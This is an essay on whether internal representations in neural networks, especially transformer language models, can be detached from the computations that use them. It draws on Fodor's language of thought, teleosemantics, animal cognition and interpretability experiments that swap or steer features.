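# Whether neural network representations are detachable from the computations that use them

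## What a representation in a neural network is

An artificial neural network is a computing system that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing long lists of numbers through a series of steps. A training procedure produces the rules for these steps by adjusting the network's settings over many examples until the outputs are right. Researchers routinely call the network's internal states between input and output representations, for example of an edge in a picture, the grammatical number of a noun, or the country in which a city lies. Philosophers of mind use the word more strictly, for a state that stands for something else, guides what a system does about that thing, and can be incorrect.

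One dispute is whether network states are representations in the stricter sense. Another is whether such a state can be detached from the computation in which it occurs and used by another process, or exists only as part of that computation. Both disputes depend on a few philosophical concepts and a few facts about how the networks work.

### Information, representation and use

In one sense of "mean", one thing can mean another without anybody intending it, because the two reliably go together and a person who knows about one can infer the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the examples of smoke, which means fire, and eighty rings in a stump, which mean that the tree was about eighty years old.

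*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) takes as a starting point mutual information, which measures how much information one variable carries about another. It is defined as I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the average uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Y. Suppose a forester knows only that a tree has one of eight equally likely ages, which is an uncertainty of 3 bits. A clean ring count removes all of that uncertainty, so the rings carry 3 bits about the age. Mutual information is symmetric, so the age carries as much information about the rings. Representation is not symmetric, since a map can represent a city without the city representing the map. Information of this kind also cannot be false. If a drought year leaves no ring and the count comes out one short, the error is in the forester's conclusion about the age.

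A representation can be wrong. In an example from *What does it mean to represent?* (2022), the sight of a piece of rope triggers a person's "snake" state, which is wrong because it stands for a snake and there is none. It is surprisingly hard to explain why this counts as an error. If the state stands for whatever reliably causes it, and ropes in poor light are among the causes, then it stands for "snake or rope in poor light" and was correct. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise it as an objection to machine-learning research that infers what a network represents from correlations alone. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, illustrate the difficulty with a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image. The wearer reaches to the wrong side, and the natural explanation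 is that the visual system misrepresents where things are. Yet the inner state depends on the scene just as strongly as it would without the glasses, so the error can't be detected by measuring correlation.

A common reply appeals to function and holds that the state stands for snakes because evolution or learning kept it for dealing with snakes, even if other things also trigger it. In Ruth Millikan's version, what a signal stands for depends on its user. *Teleosemantics* explains her terms with monkeys that run into the trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. The monkey that calls is the producer, and the monkey that acts on the call is the consumer. The first call stands for a leopard because climbing a tree is a suitable response to a leopard. In a neural network, the consumer is usually a later part of the same computation.

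A state can carry information that nothing uses, and fields differ on whether to call such a state a representation. Baker and colleagues sort existing usage into states that carry information, states that carry useful information in a usable format, and states that the system in fact uses. They don't call any of these notions the correct one, since each serves different research. Machine learning mostly uses the loosest notion, under which any non-constant function of the input represents the input. William Ramsey, a philosopher whom Yetman cites, complains that this turns the representational theory of mind into a "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind" and leaves it with little content.

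Yetman proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a thing: the state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour towards the thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. His example is a map of Toronto. Someone who can only use the map to soak up spilled milk does not exploit its information about the streets. The map also carries information about the ink at the printing works, but a walker does not use that information, so the map does not represent the ink for the walker. Yetman deliberately does not require the behaviour to succeed. A person who always aligns the compass rose the wrong way round is still using the map to navigate, even though they reliably get lost.

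### Vehicle and content

"It is raining" and "Es regnet" have no words in common, but an English speaker learns the same thing from the first as a German speaker does from the second. Philosophers call the marks or sounds the vehicle and what they convey the content. The same vehicle can also convey different contents depending on its consumer, which here is the reader. The letters "gift" on a parcel mean a present to an English reader and poison to a German reader.

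Machine-learning writing often uses "feature" both for a part of a network and for what that part represents. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects passages from two influential papers that treat features sometimes as parts of a network, connected by weights, and sometimes as things in a picture, such as a cat's eyes and whiskers. A claim that a model "has a France feature" can therefore mean that the model distinguishes France from other places, or that some identifiable part of the model does so, and evidence for the first claim is not by itself evidence for the second.

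### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a vehicle, if there is one, has to be somewhere in the following sequence.

1. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary.
2. The network replaces each token by a vector, a list of numbers. In small models the list has hundreds of entries, in large ones up to tens of thousands. At this stage the vector encodes little beyond which token it is.
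3. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. The attention part of a layer moves information between positions: at each position it forms a weighted sum of material drawn from that token and those before it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention can carry information about "class" to the position of "it". The other part of the layer, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes every position on its own.
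4. After the last layer the network multiplies the final vector by a fixed matrix, which yields a score for each token in the vocabulary. From the scores come probabilities for the next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

Each layer adds to the vector it receives rather than replacing it. If h is the vector at some position, the attention part computes a vector a and the network sets h ← h + a; the MLP then computes m from the result and the network sets h ← h + m. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, since the stream does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by one matrix and "writes" to it through another. Whatever a layer adds stays in the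 stream for every later layer, unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative.

The attention part contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head uses only a small portion of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so different heads can use separate portions without interfering with each other. *Talking Heads* found this in two trained language models, where earlier layers write to narrow portions of the stream and later layers read from them.

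A neural network involves two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are the entries of the network's matrices, which training fixes and which are the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input, including the residual stream at every layer. A sentence about Paris and a sentence about Lima produce different activations with the same weights.

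### Where a vehicle might be

The simplest candidate for a representation is a single unit, whose activation is one number. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* discusses a paper that describes an ideal image classifier, in which one neuron would respond only to the colour red and another only to dog snouts. But many real neurons respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues give a further reason to distrust single entries in the residual stream: rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, would change every entry but leave the model's behaviour the same.

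Directions survive such a rotation because they rotate along with the states. A direction is a fixed pattern across many units, written as a vector v of length 1. The amount of it in a state h is the dot product h · v, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. With only two units, let v be (0.6, 0.8). The state (3, 4) then scores 5, (3, −1) scores 1, and (−2, 4) scores 2. The first unit alone can't distinguish (3, 4) from (3, −1), and the second alone can't distinguish it from (−2, 4), but the direction separates it from both. Researchers can also push a state along a direction. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula that replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the size of the push. The remaining layers then run on the altered state.

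Directions are good candidates for representations partly because a later layer begins by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, which can measure in one step how much of a direction the stream contains. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* assigns a direction to each token in the vocabulary, derived from how small changes in the model's state affect, on average, its later tendency to produce that token.

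However, a clear label on a direction or pattern doesn't guarantee clear content. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examined a feature labelled "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts". It was active on "Morocco", but also on "moral" and other tokens containing "or". When the researchers set it to a high value, the model's answer about a North African country changed from Algeria to Morocco. The feature stands for Morocco if we judge it by its effects, but for something closer to a spelling if we judge it by its causes. This is a concrete case of the disjunction problem.

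Some contents may need more than one direction to represent them. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a group of jointly learned directions in the open model Mistral-7B that responds to cities, countries and continents, so the position within the group would distinguish one place from another. A vehicle could also be a region of activation space, such as a cluster of the states for all French cities.

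A representation of Paris could also be in the weights. A model that isn't running has no activations, so anything it retains about Paris must be in its weights. Researchers disagree about whether the weights hold separate items that one could point to.

### A state that carries "this city is in France"

*MIB* (2025), a set of tests for interpretability methods, uses the example prompt "Paris is on the continent of". The residual stream at the position of "Paris" may carry several facts about the city at once. The dataset behind the test, *RAVEL* (2024), lists 3,552 cities with their country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude, and is used to test whether a method can isolate one of these attributes from the rest. In MIB's version, changing only the country information should change the answer to a prompt about the country but not to one about the continent. If a method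 passes, researchers may have found the part of the residual stream that carries "this city is in France".

To show that this part represents anything, and does not merely correlate with French cities, researchers would want evidence that the model uses it and that it can be wrong. Millière and Buckner describe a test of this kind for grammatical number. In their example, a model gives a singular subject a plural verb, and a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off the activations, classifies the model's state as plural. If researchers shift the state towards singular and the model then produces the correct verb, that would be defeasible evidence that the original error was a misrepresentation. A similar test for cities could use a model that places Liège in France. The probe would classify the model's state at "Liège" as French, and the model would answer "Belgium" after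 researchers corrected that state.

Even then, Millière and Buckner note, calling a state incorrect presupposes a theory of what the state is for. Training to predict the next token selects states that help with text, so a sceptic can say that the content is only "the word 'France' fits here". They cite Mollo and Millière's reply that later training on human preferences can give internal states a function that concerns the world. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, applies a stricter standard, which requires the system's own organisation, and not just an outside observer, to treat the mismatch as a failure. By that standard, it remains open whether network states are more than compressed statistics. Yetman's four conditions are easier to meet, and he argues that language models sometimes meet them.

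Even if a network's internal state represents something, it could still serve only one computation. When adding 27 and 35 on paper, one writes a small 1 above the tens column. The 1 represents one ten, and its only consumer is the next step of the sum. A network's representation of "this city is in France" may be similar, used only as a step toward the next word. Or it may be more like an entry in an address book, available to any computation that can use it.

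Early experiments on this question give mixed results. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that researchers replaced a "France" pattern in the company's model Claude with a "China" pattern while the model answered questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. This one swap changed the answers to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. The researchers also replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage. The model then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when told only to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Evidently, several processes use these patterns, but at least one process that depends on the same information gets it from somewhere else.

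"Any process could use it" is too loose, because a state in a network is usable only relative to some reader. Baker and colleagues explain usable format by comparison with an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only for those who hold the key. Whether a state counts as usable therefore depends on whether the reader must already exist in the same network, could be added by further training, or may belong to a different network.

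## Three meanings of "detachable"

Calling a representation "detachable" can mean at least three things. First, a state might not depend on the process that first used it. Second, the content a state carries might not depend on that particular state, because another could carry it just as well. Third, the content might not depend on any such state at all. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

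Let h be a network's internal state for some input, for example the residual stream at the word "Paris". Let v be a component of h, such as its part along a certain direction, and let c be the content that v carries, such as "this city is in France". Let F1, F2, ..., Fn be the consumers that could take v as input.

### The definitions

Suppose training shaped v to serve F1. Then v is use-detachable if at least one other consumer can also use it as carrying c, meaning that the output of some Fj, with j ≠ 1, depends on v in a way that suits c.

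The words "in a way that suits c" exclude accidental uses, such as using Yetman's map of Toronto to soak up milk. The second consumer must also use v itself. If the network computes c twice, in v for F1 and in v′ for F2, both consumers have the information, but each state has only one consumer.

A content c is vehicle-detachable if at least two different vehicles, v and v′, can each carry it. For example, "It is raining" and "Es regnet" carry the same content. A second copy of the same pattern doesn't count as a different vehicle, since photocopying would then make any written content vehicle-detachable. How much v and v′ must differ is partly a matter of choice. If the whole residual stream is rotated in the way Elhage and colleagues describe, one could call the result a new vehicle or the old one in new coordinates.

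A thought is vehicle-less if a system has the thought but no component of the system's activations or weights carries the thought's content. For example, someone walking across a room assumes the floor will hold, and would be surprised if it didn't, but perhaps nothing in their head represents the floor's strength.

This definition depends on what counts as a component. If all of h and all the weights together count as one, every content has a vehicle and the claim is false by definition. A reasonable restriction is that it must be possible to remove c by changing v while leaving most of the system's other contents alone. A content spread thinly over thousands of units can pass this test, so it may still have a vehicle.

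### Why the claims come apart

A building might have one temperature sensor, whose reading goes to the heating, the window blinds and a display in the lobby. The reading is use-detachable because it has several consumers. Its content is not vehicle-detachable within the building, because no other state of the building carries the temperature. A caretaker could write the temperature on a slip of paper, but almost any content is vehicle-detachable if every possible vehicle counts. The useful question is therefore which vehicles a given system, or a given pair of systems, has.

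The reverse case resembles an example that Gärdenfors (1995) borrows from the zoologist Sverre Sjölander in *Cued and Detached Representations in Animal Cognition*. A snake strikes at a mouse by sight or by sensing its heat. The bitten mouse usually runs off, and the snake then follows its smell, even if the mouse dies in front of it. The snake relies on touch alone to find the head and start swallowing. If we allow that sight and smell both carry "the mouse is there", this content has two vehicles, each tied to its own stage of the hunt. Gärdenfors doubts that the snake represents the mouse at all, since the three systems don't communicate except that one takes over when another finishes. A cat, by contrast, combines what it sees, hears and smells, and waits outside a hole for a mouse it can't currently sense. He credits the cat with one central representation, which is the sort of state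 that several processes could use.

Vehicle-less thought is a much stronger claim than vehicle-detachability, though both can hide behind the phrase "c needs no particular vehicle". A ferry company with two boats needs neither boat in particular, since either can make the crossing, but it can't run a ferry without boats. The phrase has the same two readings:

- For every vehicle v, it is possible to think c without v.
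- It is possible to think c without any vehicle.

If two vehicles can each carry c on their own, the first reading follows but the second does not. Fodor, who takes thinking to operate on inner symbols, can accept the first but has to reject the second, at least for thoughts that take part in reasoning. Finding c in one direction in one network and in a different direction in another would support only the first reading, because c would still have a vehicle in each network.

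### Beliefs and the states behind them

In the philosophy of mind, the concept closest to use-detachability is inferential promiscuity, a term Stich uses in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978). Given suitable further beliefs, almost any belief can help lead a person to almost any other. Stich contrasts beliefs with subdoxastic states, which help produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves.

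One of Stich's examples comes from experiments in which the vision researcher Béla Julesz showed each eye a copy of a random pattern of black and white dots on a 100 by 100 grid. People saw no depth when the copies were identical, but when Julesz shifted a section of one copy sideways, they saw that section in front of or behind the rest and couldn't say why. Presumably some state of the visual system registers the shift. According to Stich, this state can lead only to beliefs about apparent depth and perhaps a few other visible features. Someone who *believed* that a dot lay a little further toward the nose on the left retina could combine that belief with others and conclude almost anything. They could also acquire the belief in many ways, such as from an instrument or a trustworthy friend, while probably no belief can bring about the visual state. Promiscuity therefore concerns both what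 a state can lead to and what can lead to it, while use-detachability concerns only what it can lead to.

Stich's other main example is grammar. Suppose a speaker's language system stores a grammatical rule r, and the speaker comes to believe that if r, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. The speaker won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the stored rule doesn't combine with the belief. A linguist who also believes r will draw that conclusion. In this example, the rule is vehicle-detachable, since the linguist's belief and the speaker's stored state both carry it, and the two vehicles have very different consumers. Stich suspects, however, that speakers don't store rules in this form.

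Yet the stored state may be use-detachable too. Stich grants that it plausibly helps people both understand speech and judge whether a sentence is grammatical. If those are separate processes, then two processes use the state, which is enough for use-detachability but far too few for promiscuity. A network state used by two or three processes might likewise be no more belief-like than a stored rule of grammar.

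Gilbert Harman's view, which Stich criticises, would remove the boundary between beliefs and subdoxastic states. Harman held that perception involves inference all the way down to the stimulation of the retina, and that whatever serves as data for an inference is to that extent believed. Stich agrees that inference may well go that deep, but he rejects the principle that only beliefs can take part in it. His choice seems better, because one kind of state can still enter into a wider range of inferences than the other, whichever of them we call beliefs.

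### Triggers and combinations

Gärdenfors uses the word "detached", but to mean independent of a stimulus. He calls a representation cued if it stands for something in the present situation or was triggered by something in a recent one. For example, a cat has a cued representation when it hears a crunching sound in the closet and comes to believe there is a mouse inside. A detached representation needs no such trigger. Gärdenfors's example is a chimpanzee that walks away from a termite hill, breaks off a twig, strips the leaves and comes back to fish for termites. The chimpanzee must have had the stick and its use in mind before the stick existed.

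The cat may use its cued representation for many things, such as listening, pouncing and waiting. Conversely, Gärdenfors thinks dogs can dream about hunting, and a dreamt mouse is detached from the dog's surroundings even if nothing outside the dream uses it. His distinction is awkward to apply to language models, since a model computes nothing until it receives an input. In one sense every activation is cued, even when the model answers a question about Lima that doesn't name the city.

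In *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009), the philosopher Elisabeth Camp treats stimulus-independence as one requirement for having concepts. A thinker must be able to entertain many of the thoughts it could form by combining its representational abilities, without directly confronting the situations those thoughts are about. She links this ability to working out how to achieve a goal, which requires considering a state of affairs that does not yet exist.

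Her account builds on the generality constraint, which Gareth Evans proposed in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Roughly, someone who can think that a is F and that b is G must also be able to think that a is G and that b is F. Whether the parts of a representation can recombine in this way is independent of use-detachability, which concerns what can use the whole representation. A fire alarm has no parts to recombine, but it can send people outside, summon the fire brigade and unlock the doors. Conversely, a form might accept any name with any street yet be read by only one office.

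### Knowledge locked inside a procedure

A consumer may need a lot of computation to get at some information. David Kirsh argued in *When Is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990) that how explicit information is depends on how readily a system can get at it. The expressions "91" and "7 × 13" stand for the same number. A reader can see immediately from the second that the number is divisible by 7, but has to calculate to learn this from the first. The first is better for telling whether the number is greater than 90. So explicitness, like use-detachability, is relative to a consumer, but it measures how much computation a consumer needs to use a state, not how many consumers can do that computation.

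Andy Clark and Annette Karmiloff-Smith, in *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993), discuss knowledge embedded in a procedure that works well. In Karmiloff-Smith's experiments, children who could already draw a house or a person had to draw one that didn't exist. Children aged about four to six mostly changed the size or shape of a part, or left something out. Children aged about eight to ten also moved parts to odd places and added parts from other things, such as wings on a house. The younger children could draw both wings and houses, but apparently couldn't yet take a piece of one drawing routine and use it in the other.

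Karmiloff-Smith calls the later change representational redescription, in which the mind takes information already embodied in a procedure and re-encodes it in a new format that other processes can use. In the notation above, F1 is still the only process that can use v, while a new vehicle v′ carries roughly the same content and has more consumers. This requires the content to be vehicle-detachable, but v need not become use-detachable. If an experiment trains a network further and then finds old information being used in a new task, the training may have given an existing state a new consumer or produced a new state. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith doubted that the neural networks of their day would redescribe their own knowledge without help.

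### Two hard cases

Ruth Millikan uses the term "pushmi-pullyu representations" for signals that describe and command at the same time. For example, a honeybee's dance describes where nectar is and directs other bees to fly there. If fifty bees follow one dance, it has fifty consumers, but they all do the same thing with it. It would be odd to call the dance use-detachable just because fifty bees follow it. The definition should therefore count kinds of consumer, distinguished by what they do with c, so that the fifty bees count as one kind.

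If a bee could use the same dance to avoid the place, it would be using the description without obeying the command. Millikan holds that a purely descriptive representation can guide action only together with another representation that sets a goal. This suggests a test. If changing the goal changes what the system does with v while v still carries c, the description is detachable from the command. A network's state for "this city is in France" might fail this test. If all it ever does is raise the score of the word "France", it is both a description of the city and a command to produce that word.

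Bees also raise the question of how narrow a set of uses can be. Carruthers (2004), in *On Being Simple Minded*, argues that ants and bees have minds. On his account, a mind must have beliefs and desires that are real, distinct states, and their internal structure must determine how they interact to select an action. An animal meets this requirement if it can use one mental map for a variety of goals, but not if it only runs through a fixed routine. A foraging bee's record of where the nectar is plausibly has at least two consumers, since the bee uses it to fly back and to dance for others.

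But a bee seems able to recombine what it represents only within a small range of topics, and some philosophers hold that a creature without full generality has no concepts. Carruthers replies in *Invertebrate Minds* that humans meet this generality constraint because they can creatively suppose things, and that thinking as such doesn't require meeting it. Carruthers (2012), in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, separates several versions of the constraint and claims that the well-motivated ones support invertebrate concepts. A modest version might require only that each concept combine with some others, so that a bee that can represent nectar to the north can also represent nectar to the east, or pollen to the north. Tetzlaff (2006), in *Bee-ing There*, goes further and argues that the systematic way bees navigate is a reason to credit them with a kind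 of language of thought. His argument assumes that symbol-processing theories explain such abilities better than neural network theories do.

Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, objects that bees do not satisfy the generality constraint and also fall short on concept individuation, which concerns what settles which concept a creature has. Part of this dispute is about which constraint applies. *Varieties of the generality constraint* warns that arguments run into trouble when philosophers appeal to the constraint without specifying an interpretation. Aguilera Dreyse (2013), in *Mindedness*, further objects that Carruthers's conditions would also admit artefacts that we have no good reason to credit with minds.

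That objection may well succeed against a theory of minds, but it doesn't affect use-detachability. We can establish that a car's navigation system uses one record of the car's position both to plan a route and to draw a map without deciding whether the system thinks. The bee is an example of use-detachability within a small domain. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, calls this condition "islands of practical rationality". She argues that animals can have reasons for action that hold only in a specific context, without the inferential promiscuity of human belief.

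### Degrees, and concepts as an interface

These cases suggest that use-detachability comes in degrees. Stich's visual state has very few consumers, the bee's location record has a few more, and a human belief has a great many. Even human beliefs fall short of the ideal because, as Stich notes, people don't draw every inference that logic permits. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that both the states people express in words and non-verbal states meet tests such as inferential integration only imperfectly. It holds that we may overestimate the sophistication of the former and underestimate that of the latter.

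It is safer to compare degrees of use-detachability by sets of consumers than by counting consumers, because the count depends on where one consumer ends and the next begins. The four answers that changed when Anthropic's researchers swapped "France" for "China" could involve four consumers, or one that looks up facts about countries. Let C(v) be the set of consumers that can use v. Then v is at least as use-detachable as w if C(v) contains everything in C(w). Often neither set contains the other, and then there may be no answer as to which state is more detachable.

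The far end of the scale resembles human concepts as Shea (2024) describes them in *Concepts at the Interface*. He takes a concept to be both a component of reasoning and a key to stored information. When someone thinks about what sport to play this week, the concept SPORT is part of a sentence-like thought. It also gives access to remembered facts, such as that ultimate frisbee is easy to get into, and to special-purpose systems that can simulate what playing would involve physically and how it would feel. These systems only have to respond to the concept, and needn't build their own representations out of concepts. A state can therefore have very different consumers that don't all share a format.

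Shea also distinguishes the store of information about a category from the representation that a person manipulates while thinking, since each occasion activates only a small part of the store. In a neural network, the weights roughly correspond to the store, and a pattern in the residual stream corresponds to the representation and makes some of the stored information available. On this view, the pattern can be use-detachable even if most of the stored information is not.

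Shea adds that in deliberation, people hold several such representations together, as if in a workspace, and let each influence the others. Someone entering a party may see that the nearest group looks tense and take a physically more awkward route across the room, weighing an emotional expectation against a bodily one. A representation can have several consumers without being used this way. The building's temperature reading goes to the heating, the blinds and the display, but nothing weighs the temperature against the cost of fuel or the occupants' wishes. A network state could likewise feed many processes that never combine their results.

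An interface in Shea's sense would also affect how errors spread. If several processes read one shared state, a mistake in that state should cause errors in all of them, and correcting it should fix them all, whereas if each process has its own copy, one can go wrong while the others still work. Claude's answers about France changed together, as they would if they depended on one shared state. Claude still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap of "Spanish" for "French", as it would if its answers and its prose relied on different vehicles for much the same content.

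## Fodor: thoughts as relations to inner symbols

Jerry Fodor held that thinking operates on symbols in the head, much as written arithmetic operates on numerals. His book *The Language of Thought* (1975) revived the old idea of a mental language, often called Mentalese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Mentalese has words that combine into sentences, and the meaning of a sentence depends on its words and their arrangement. On this view, someone who believes that whales are mammals and that Moby Dick is a whale has two such sentences in their head, and can derive from them a third, that Moby Dick is a mammal. Fodor's argument for Mentalese was that the best scientific theories of thinking already assume it.

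A symbol of this kind is a vehicle that many processes might use. Fodor doesn't call it "detachable" in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*, the 1980 paper that sets out much of the view, so sorting his premises by the kind of detachability they support is a reconstruction. The closest wording in the paper seems to be a quotation from William James, who complains that an older psychology treated the soul as "a detached existent", cut off from its environment.

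### The same symbol in different attitudes

Fodor's 1980 paper begins with the thought that Marvin is melancholy. To think this is to represent Marvin as melancholy, and nobody can do that without standing in some relation to a representation with that content. A mental state therefore has two parts that vary separately. Change the representation, and the thought is about Sam instead of Marvin. Change the relation, and the person hopes or doubts that Marvin is melancholy instead of thinking it. The encyclopedia gives the general form for belief:

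X believes that p if and only if X stands in the relation believes\* to some symbol S, and S means that p.

The asterisk marks a relation to a symbol, which philosophers picture as having the symbol in a "belief box". The box is a role, not a place in the brain. A symbol is in the belief box if the person reasons from it and acts on it in the way typical of beliefs. The same symbol can be in a "desire box" instead. Aydede points out in *Language of Thought Hypothesis* that different people can also share one such object of thought.

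Suppose Anna hopes that the bakery is open, walks there and sees that it is. On Fodor's view, a symbol that was in her desire box is now in her belief box. Because it is the same symbol, a process that only compares shapes can detect that she got what she wanted. If hopes and beliefs used unrelated codes, she would need a translator between them. The premise of a shared code supports use-detachability, since the processes that handle desires and those that handle beliefs can use the same symbol. But the symbol is the same only in type. Anna may have a separate copy in each box, just as two pages can contain the same word, and a copy in one box may be used by only one process.

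Fodor makes a similar claim about the parts of a symbol. Someone who intends to cook and to phone home has a complex sentence in the intention box, and part of it is the same type of symbol as the whole sentence in the box of someone who only intends to cook. Reasoning depends on such parts. From "if it rains, the match is off" and "it rains", a thinker can derive "the match is off" because those words occur, in the same form, inside the first sentence. Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn later argued that neural networks lack parts of this kind unless they implement a symbol system.

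### The formality condition

These claims belong to what Fodor calls the representational theory of mind. His computational theory adds a restriction, the formality condition, under which mental processes have access only to the formal properties of representations. "Formal" means roughly "to do with shape", though Fodor concedes he can't define it exactly. It excludes semantic properties such as truth, reference and meaning. Rotating a mental image would count as a formal operation, even though an image has no obvious syntax.

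One of Fodor's examples is a machine that answers baseball questions. Asked which National League pitcher has had the most wins since Dizzy Dean, it prints that Robin Roberts won 28. The programmer can read this as a statement about Robin Roberts, but the reading has no effect on what the machine does. Fodor makes the same point about a program by Terry Winograd, which he describes as "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot". The program discussed, in something close to English, how it rearranged blocks that did not exist. Winograd had set the machine's memory to what it would have been if the blocks were real, and the program ran just as well.

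Transformers trivially meet the formality condition. An MLP multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, and the same weights and inputs would give the same output even if Paris were not in France.

Fodor also sketches an argument that no mind could escape the condition. The instructions "if the milk is off, pour it away" and "if you believe the milk is off, pour it away" require different actions when your belief about the milk is false. But you can try to follow the first only by finding out as best you can whether the milk is off, and then acting on what you believe. An instruction to pour the milk away if it is off, whether or not you believe it is, would therefore be of little help.

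If processes respond only to form, a difference in content can affect what someone does only if it comes with a difference in form. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, who was his mother. He thought of her as "Jocasta", and would have behaved very differently if he had thought of her as "my mother". Fodor explains this by saying that the two descriptions are different symbols, so they can have different effects.

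The converse fails, because symbols with the same form can have different contents. When Sam and Misha each think "I'm ill", one may be right and the other wrong. Fodor also describes two thoughts that differ in form but share a content, at least on one way of counting contents. If Sam thinks "I'm sick" and a friend thinks of Sam "he's sick", both think that Sam is sick, so the content is vehicle-detachable. How many contents are vehicle-detachable depends on how finely one divides them. "The Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" are two vehicles for one content if content is just the planet they refer to, but Fodor's 1980 paper counts a belief about the Morning Star and a belief about the Evening Star as different in content.

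The formality condition also makes it easier for a symbol to gain another consumer, because the new process only has to respond to the symbol's form. But the condition could hold even if every symbol had only one consumer.

### Content from the world

If form doesn't settle what a symbol is about, something else must. In 1980 Fodor suggested that his thoughts about Robin Roberts are about Roberts because of some causal relation between the two men. He doubted that psychologists could build a science of such relations. To state a law connecting salt with thoughts about salt, they would need a description of salt that belongs in a law, such as "NaCl", which they could get only from chemistry. Since people think about everything, psychologists would have to wait until all the other sciences were finished.

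Fodor later tried to give at least a sufficient condition for a symbol to have a certain content. *Has content been naturalized?* describes two requirements he placed on such a theory. It must be physicalistic, which rules out unexplained terms such as "refers to" and "means that". It must also be atomistic, so it must allow that a thinker could have one contentful state without having any others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* accordingly describes concepts in his theory as unstructured atoms that get their content from informational relations to the environment. For example, the concept CAT would not contain the concept ANIMAL.

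Fodor introduced his own proposal, the asymmetric dependency theory, in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and refined it in 1990, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on causal theories. He meant it to solve the disjunction problem. Cats cause a thinker to produce the symbol CAT, but so do pictures of cats. The symbol means cats, and not "cats or pictures of cats", because the second connection depends on the first but not vice versa. If cats didn't cause the symbol, pictures of cats wouldn't either, but cats would still cause it if pictures of them didn't. Likewise, a rope triggers the "snake" state only because snakes do.

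It isn't always clear which of a feature's responses depends on the other. The "Morocco" feature, for example, also responds to "moral". If it responds to "Morocco" only because of the letters "or", then removing its response to those letters would also remove its response to "Morocco", but the reverse need not hold. By Fodor's theory, the feature would then stand for a spelling, even though increasing its activation makes the model answer "Morocco".

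In Fodor's theory, a symbol's content depends on its causal connection to what it represents, not on what a thinker does with it. This premise separates content from use more directly than any of his others. If a new process starts to use CAT, the symbol keeps its causal connection to cats and therefore its content. On Millikan's consumer-based theory, a new consumer might change that content. Fodor's premise explains how a thinker can use CAT in one process after another and still be thinking about cats. But it also allows a state to have content that nothing uses, so finding that a state in a network has content in this sense wouldn't show how many processes can use it.

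### Why a thought still needs a vehicle

Fodor holds that a content doesn't depend on any particular symbol or use, but that a train of thought requires symbols. He takes thinking to be a causal sequence of symbols, each of which has its effects through its form. A content has no form of its own, so it can affect what happens next only if a symbol carries it. Crane (1990), in *The Language of Thought*, stresses that supporters of the view literally mean that whoever has a belief, a desire or a hope has a sentence with that content "written" in their head.

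Fodor restricts this claim to states that play a causal part in a mental process, under the slogan "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". Without the restriction, the claim would be absurd. Most people believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter, but few had a sentence to that effect in their heads before somebody mentioned it. The belief is tacit until then, and a tacit belief needs no symbol. The assumption that a floor will hold can also be tacit, provided it plays no part in the decision to cross the room. If it does play a part, Fodor has to say that some symbol represented it.

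In a 1977 review of *The Language of Thought*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an example that seems to break this rule. A designer of chess programs had told him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful, since an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. The program represented a great deal explicitly, but nothing in it amounted to "I should get my queen out early". Dennett saw no reason to expect human beliefs to correspond to inner states any more directly.

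Such a program might give higher scores to positions in which its pieces can reach many squares. The queen can reach more squares than any other piece, so the program tends to bring it out, even though none of its instructions is about when to move the queen.

The reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy bases on *Psychosemantics*, distinguishes the representations a system manipulates from the rules by which it manipulates them. The program represents positions on the board, and perhaps some rules for moving pieces. It never consults a rule about getting the queen out, so Fodor's theory doesn't require a symbol for one. People likewise draw valid conclusions without consulting the laws of logic.

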